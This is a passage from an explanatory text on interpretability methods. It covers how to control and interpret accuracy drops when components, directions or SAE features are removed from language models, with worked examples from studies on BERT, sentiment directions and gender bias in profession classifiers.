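With whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the average gap was 0.7 points under one method of choosing components and 5.4 under another. Removing the components chosen for another task typically harmed a task about as much as removing its own. The sets passed the comparison with random components but were largely not specific to their tasks, because they shared many feed-forward blocks. Addition was an exception in a stricter version of the experiment, which kept only components that recurred in every example. Removing the components in addition's set but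 not in another task's eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

With individual neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so the neurons chosen for one task mattered much more to that task than those chosen for other tasks. But the neurons that mattered also varied from example to example. Under the first method, a task's set made up only about 4% of those that mattered on a typical example. A drop can therefore be specific to a task without showing that the network uses a single mechanism throughout that task.

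### Choosing the comparisons

Suppose a researcher removes five of a sentiment classifier's 32 filters and accuracy falls by 6 points. The natural comparison is with the drops from removing many random sets of five filters. The random sets' pooled scores should be similar in size and spread to those of the chosen set, because removing larger values disturbs the network more. If the chosen set causes a larger drop than all of 99 random sets, the $p$-value is 1 in 100. A single random set isn't enough for this test, since it may happen to contain an important filter or none.

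A random-feature baseline needs as many filters as the trained network, random weights with the same spread as the trained ones, and a newly trained final layer. If the baseline reaches 80% accuracy and the intact network 83%, learning the filters added only 3 points. The 6-point drop would still be real, but some of it would reflect the final layer's dependence on the particular inputs it was trained on, which a new final layer might not need.

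Comparing the drop with one on an unrelated task takes more planning, because a small sentiment classifier performs only one task. The researcher could train a second final layer on the same filters to sort the reviews by film genre, then remove the five filters and measure the drop in accuracy on both tasks. If only sentiment accuracy fell, that would suggest that the filters matter specifically for sentiment, while similar drops on both tasks would suggest that they carry more general information about the text. The two tasks should be about equally hard and leave similar room for accuracy to fall, since an easy task with many redundant clues can lose little accuracy from a removal that would cause a large drop on a harder task.

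## Does an accuracy drop show that the network uses a concept people can understand?

Suppose removing one filter from a sentiment classifier lowers its accuracy by 3 points, more than removing any other filter with similar scores. A researcher reads the filter's ten highest-scoring phrases and calls it a praise filter. The drop is good evidence that the filter matters, but it would have been the same whatever the researcher had called the filter, so the claim that the filter detects praise needs its own evidence.

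Whether the network relies on a filter is a separate question from whether a description of that filter is correct. The Yelp filter described earlier responds mostly to phrases like "was super intriguing", but also to "go wrong". A description based only on the first kind of phrase would be incomplete, however much accuracy fell when the filter was removed. In the invented network with filters A, B and C, "responds to complaints" correctly describes filter C, but removing C never changes a label.

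A description of a unit can also fit the texts that activate it but miss its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two texts with little else in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

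To connect a feature's description with an accuracy drop, a researcher can use the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The researcher then removes the feature and compares the accuracy drop on those texts with the drop on the rest. Suppose the description is "mentions of refunds" and 100 of 1,000 test reviews mention one. If removing the feature makes the network misclassify 15 of those 100 reviews and 5 of the other 900, accuracy falls by 15 points on the reviews that mention refunds and about 0.6 points on the others, but by only 2 points overall.

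Part of that gap may arise because setting a feature to zero can't change the label of a text on which the feature was already zero. Any description that predicts the feature's activity well will therefore tend to produce a gap. A stricter test would compare the feature with others that are active on the same reviews.

### Erasing parts of speech from BERT

Researchers can also start from a concept and erase whatever reveals it in the network's internal values. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. Their method of erasure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has four steps:

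1. Record BERT's internal values $\mathbf{h}$ for many words, each with a label such as its part of speech.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label from $\mathbf{h}$.
3. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction $\mathbf{w}$, the new values are
$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{h}\rangle}{\langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{w}\rangle}\,\mathbf{w}$$
4. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until a probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

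With $\mathbf{w}=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\mathbf{h}=(2,1)$, the probe's score is 2. Step 3 gives $\mathbf{h}'=(0.8,-0.6)$, whose score is 0. Every word's score becomes 0 in this way, so the probe can no longer tell the words apart. The researchers then pass the erased values to BERT's word-prediction layer, whose weights stay the same.

Erasing a simple set of parts of speech took 22 rounds. The probe had 12 classes, so each round removed 12 directions, for a total of 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many is enough to harm performance whatever the directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also erased the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy in that setting was about 94% before any erasure.

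| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word accuracy, random directions erased (%) | Word accuracy, property erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
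| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Erasing grammatical relations lowers accuracy the most, by 87 points, but erasing random directions lowers it by almost 82. Erasing the 12-class parts of speech lowers accuracy by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that both properties are important for predicting words, but their results support this much more strongly for parts of speech. In a version where BERT had to predict a hidden word, accuracy was 4.67% after erasing either grammatical relations or random directions, which by their criterion is no evidence that BERT uses the relations.

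Phrase boundaries show that a network can encode information without relying on it. A probe could detect them in BERT with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information.

The most convincing evidence about parts of speech is that accuracy fell much more on some word classes than on others. In the hidden-word version, erasing the 12 classes lowered accuracy by 66 points on determiners such as "the" and by 74 on conjunctions, but by only 9 on nouns and 12 on verbs. This would be expected if the erased information was about word class, because knowing that a missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Random erasure lowered accuracy by 5 points on conjunctions and did not lower it on determiners. BERT also predicted words of the wrong class, such as "rotate"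 for "and" and "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number for which it predicted a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982.

### Concepts that occur together

Concept removal also damages other concepts that are correlated with the target. INLP continues until no linear probe can predict the label, so it has to erase anything that helps a linear probe do so. For example, if horror films get worse reviews than other films, genre helps predict sentiment. Erasing sentiment completely then also erases some information about genre, and the loss of either could cause a later drop in accuracy.

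Elazar and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role. To test for it, they restore the erased property. They attach 32 numbers that identify the word's correct label to the values left after erasure, then train these numbers and a new word-prediction layer. If the erasure had mainly removed other information, restoring the label should not recover the lost accuracy.

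For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on visible words rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, higher than before the erasure. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had removed more than information about those relations.

This control is easier to pass than it seems, because it adds training and a correct label that BERT never had. Elazar and colleagues found that adding both to the intact values raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means 97% or 98%, not 94%. The 12-class result reaches that level, but the 45-class result is only 92.7%. The problem is worse for hidden words, where restoring the 12-class label brought accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%, because the label reveals the class of the word that BERT has to guess. That gain could conceal the loss of other information.

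Another answer is to choose the texts more carefully. If positive reviews are equally common in every genre, genre no longer predicts sentiment by itself, and a probe is less likely to use it. But this only removes correlations the researcher has thought of.

### The sentiment direction

Erasing a single direction disturbs a network much less than erasing hundreds. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for one direction that separates positive from negative text. Their simplest method was to average a language model's internal values for positive adjectives in short, formulaic film reviews and subtract the average for negative ones. Four other methods gave similar directions.

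To check that "sentiment" described the direction well, they took words with extreme values along it in GPT-2 small from ordinary web pages and had GPT-4 judge the words' sentiment. Depending on the method, 78% to 89% had the sentiment that the direction predicted. This goes further than the work on the sentiment neuron, which tested it mainly on reviews.

They then removed the direction from Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model classified sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) by giving a higher probability to either "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Tigges and colleagues kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. After they erased the direction at every word and in every layer, it fell to 62%. As a share of the accuracy above chance, the loss was

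$$\frac{100-62}{100-50}=76\%$$

Erasing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

The 76% probably overstates the effect on an ordinary test set. The test included only examples the classifier had originally answered correctly, so removing the direction could only introduce errors, whereas on a full test set it would also correct some. Random directions are also a weak comparison, since most of them may have little to do with anything in the text. A direction for a review's topic or formality would be a harder test, particularly if its values varied as much as those of the sentiment direction.

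Swapping values gives more specific evidence than erasing them. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues swapped the values of positive and negative phrases along the sentiment direction. Doing this in one layer reversed the model's preference in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Erasure could lower accuracy by disrupting the model in general, but a swap has to push each answer towards the opposite label, as the description of the direction predicts. Tigges and colleagues still suspect that the direction may combine several more specific kinds of sentiment.

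### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A person's description can also determine which features to remove. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Each classifier was a linear layer on top of a language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B.

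The researchers used SAEs to divide the models' internal values into features and estimated which ones affected the classifiers most. This gave 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then set all the features they had judged irrelevant to zero.

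The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Marks and colleagues report how often each classifier's labels matched profession, $P$, and how often they matched gender, $G$, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. From these it is possible to work out the accuracy $a$ on people who fit the training pattern and the accuracy $b$ on female professors and male nurses:

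$$a=P+G-\tfrac12,\qquad b=P-G+\tfrac12$$

| Classifier | Matches profession, $P$ (%) | Matches gender, $G$ (%) | Accuracy on male professors and female nurses, $a$ (%) | Accuracy on female professors and male nurses, $b$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, intact | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 99.3 | 24.3 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
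| The same, with the linear layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Gemma, intact | 67.7 | 81.9 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Random features removed | 67.3 | 82.3 | 99.6 | 35.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 76.0 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| The same, with the linear layer retrained | 95.0 | 52.4 | 97.4 | 92.6 |

On biographies like those in the training set, the removal lowered accuracy by 7 points for Pythia and 22 for Gemma. But accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose by 60 and 39 points, as one would expect if the features mostly detected gender. A researcher with only the first set of biographies could easily have concluded that the features detected profession.

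Retraining makes the evidence stronger. Marks and colleagues retrained the linear layer on the original biased biographies, where gender still perfectly predicted the label, and the new layer relied very little on gender. The removed features therefore seem to have held most of the gender information that was easy to use.

The result supports the 55 descriptions as a group, but a few could be wrong without affecting it much. The random control is also weak, because most SAE features are inactive on any given text. A more demanding test would remove the 12 Pythia features that the researchers judged relevant. If their judgements were right, the classifier should get worse at recognising profession and keep its reliance on gender. Marks and colleagues compared their choices with 55 features picked for their measured effect on gender accuracy, using labels from the balanced set. Removing those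 features also gave 88.5% accuracy on profession, so choosing features by reading them worked as well as choosing them with the labels.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes two automated tests of this kind from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Spurious correlation removal disables a few features linked to a misleading clue and measures whether the classifier stops using the clue but still uses the intended signal. Targeted probe perturbation disables features linked to one class and measures whether the damage is mostly confined to that class. A high score on either test means that the SAE separates the concepts well, but it doesn't show that a written description of any one feature is correct.

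### When removal changes nothing

A drop of zero can be misleading too, because a network may use a concept somewhere other than where the researcher removed it. The phrase-boundary results above come from BERT's last layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased the same information from earlier layers in the hidden-word version, accuracy did fall. The drop was largest at layer 6 for the ends of phrases. For the starts, it was largest at layers 5 and 7, but still small. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer use them by the last.

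Later layers can also recover information erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, new probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After erasure from a later layer, the loss was 17 to 46 points. The remaining layers may have reconstructed the part of speech from other information. INLP may also have left traces that a linear probe couldn't detect until later layers had transformed them.

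When a component changes its output in a way that makes up for a missing one, researchers call this self-repair. It differs from ordinary redundancy, where the second component was supplying the same information all along. For example, let $x$ be 3 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let a network have two units:

$$A=x,\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-A)$$

The network labels a review positive if $A+B$ exceeds 1.5. In the intact network $B$ is always 0, so the label depends only on $A$. Setting $A$ to zero makes $B$ equal to $x$, and every label stays the same, which shows that the network can produce these labels without $A$. If the experimenter also holds $B$ at its original value of 0, the sum is 0 and the network misclassifies every positive review, which shows that the intact network was using $A$.

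A one-layer text CNN can't repair itself this way, because no filter receives another filter's score. Language models have many layers where this could happen, and Tigges and colleagues name self-repair as one possible reason their interventions don't account for all of the models' performance on sentiment.

In one experiment, a model read short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then predicted how one of the two would feel about an invitation. The researchers replaced the model's internal values at the commas after these statements with values from a story with the feelings reversed. They also froze the attention patterns to prevent a likely form of compensation, in which the model draws less on the commas. The model's preference for the right answer shrank by 37%. Replacing the values at the statements but not the commas shrank it by 38%, so the commas carried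 about as much of the information as the words before them.

### Neurons or SAE features?

Even a well-controlled removal is hard to describe if the removed component mixes unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these concepts.

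Marks and colleagues found strong support for this choice. They measured how few components a language model needs to choose the right verb form, such as "has" or "have". If $m(C)$ is the model's average preference for the right form when everything outside a set $C$ has its mean value, the share of the behaviour that $C$ explains is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the empty set. About 100 SAE features explained more than half of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, compared with about 1,500 neurons. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 500 and 50,000. Neurons did poorly in the profession classifier as well. The researchers could interpret almost none of them, and removing the 55 most involved in detecting gender in Pythia still left the labels matching gender 73.2% of the time.

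*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this difference to which values are counted as neurons. A feed-forward block computes a list of hidden values, applying a nonlinear function to each one separately, then multiplies them by a matrix, so each output value is a mixture of all the hidden ones. Earlier comparisons treated the output values as neurons. Using the hidden values instead made the sets about 100 times smaller in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a better ranking method, about 200 hidden neurons explained nearly all of the behaviour, on a par with SAE features.

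Even if a model needs only a few neurons for a task, people may not describe them correctly, so Arora and colleagues also tested some descriptions. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they picked 23 of 257 neurons, choosing ones with meaningful automated descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's values up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", even though that group's description was also plausible. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state.

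Retraining an SAE may not produce the same features. The earlier experiments on image encoders showed this for SAEs trained with different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. When the SAE trained on less data had 5 million tokens, 2% of the features closely matched, and when it had 50 million, 29% did. Yet the scores for targeted probe perturbation hardly differed. Two SAEs can therefore do about equally well on a removal test with largely different features, so a good result doesn't show that either set contains the network's own units.

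The mismatch may matter less than those percentages suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the features that varied between seeds contributed little to prediction. Those features also clustered in small groups of directions that did recur. Removing a whole group might give a more repeatable result than removing one feature.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate cases. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually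 "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Their claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

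*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, comes closest to testing description and removal together. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a description, a second model predicted whether the neuron would activate in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. It also predicted the neuron's value word by word. When the researchers removed the neuron and put the predicted values in its place, they reversed 73% of the damage that they considered recoverable, which would be unlikely if the description were wrong.

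The 73% figure applies to strong activations, and random text is an easy comparison. The description "sea travel" would distinguish passages about the Titanic from most other passages even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic. Passages about other ships would test the description better.

The same study found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised "expert" blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied that 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A complete account of even one prediction could therefore involve a very large number of correct descriptions, even if most neurons have one main function,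 a claim inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

The right unit to test may also depend on the part of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but not in the hidden neurons of the feed-forward blocks. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, it makes sense to look for sentiment as a direction in the residual stream, as the 2023 study did, and to test individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

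Neither hidden neurons nor SAE features remove the need for labelled examples when detecting a concept in text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled data. Repeating the profession experiment with hidden neurons would compare them more directly with SAE features, since it would use the same biographies to test whether people can pick out the gender neurons and whether the classifier can still identify professions as well without them.
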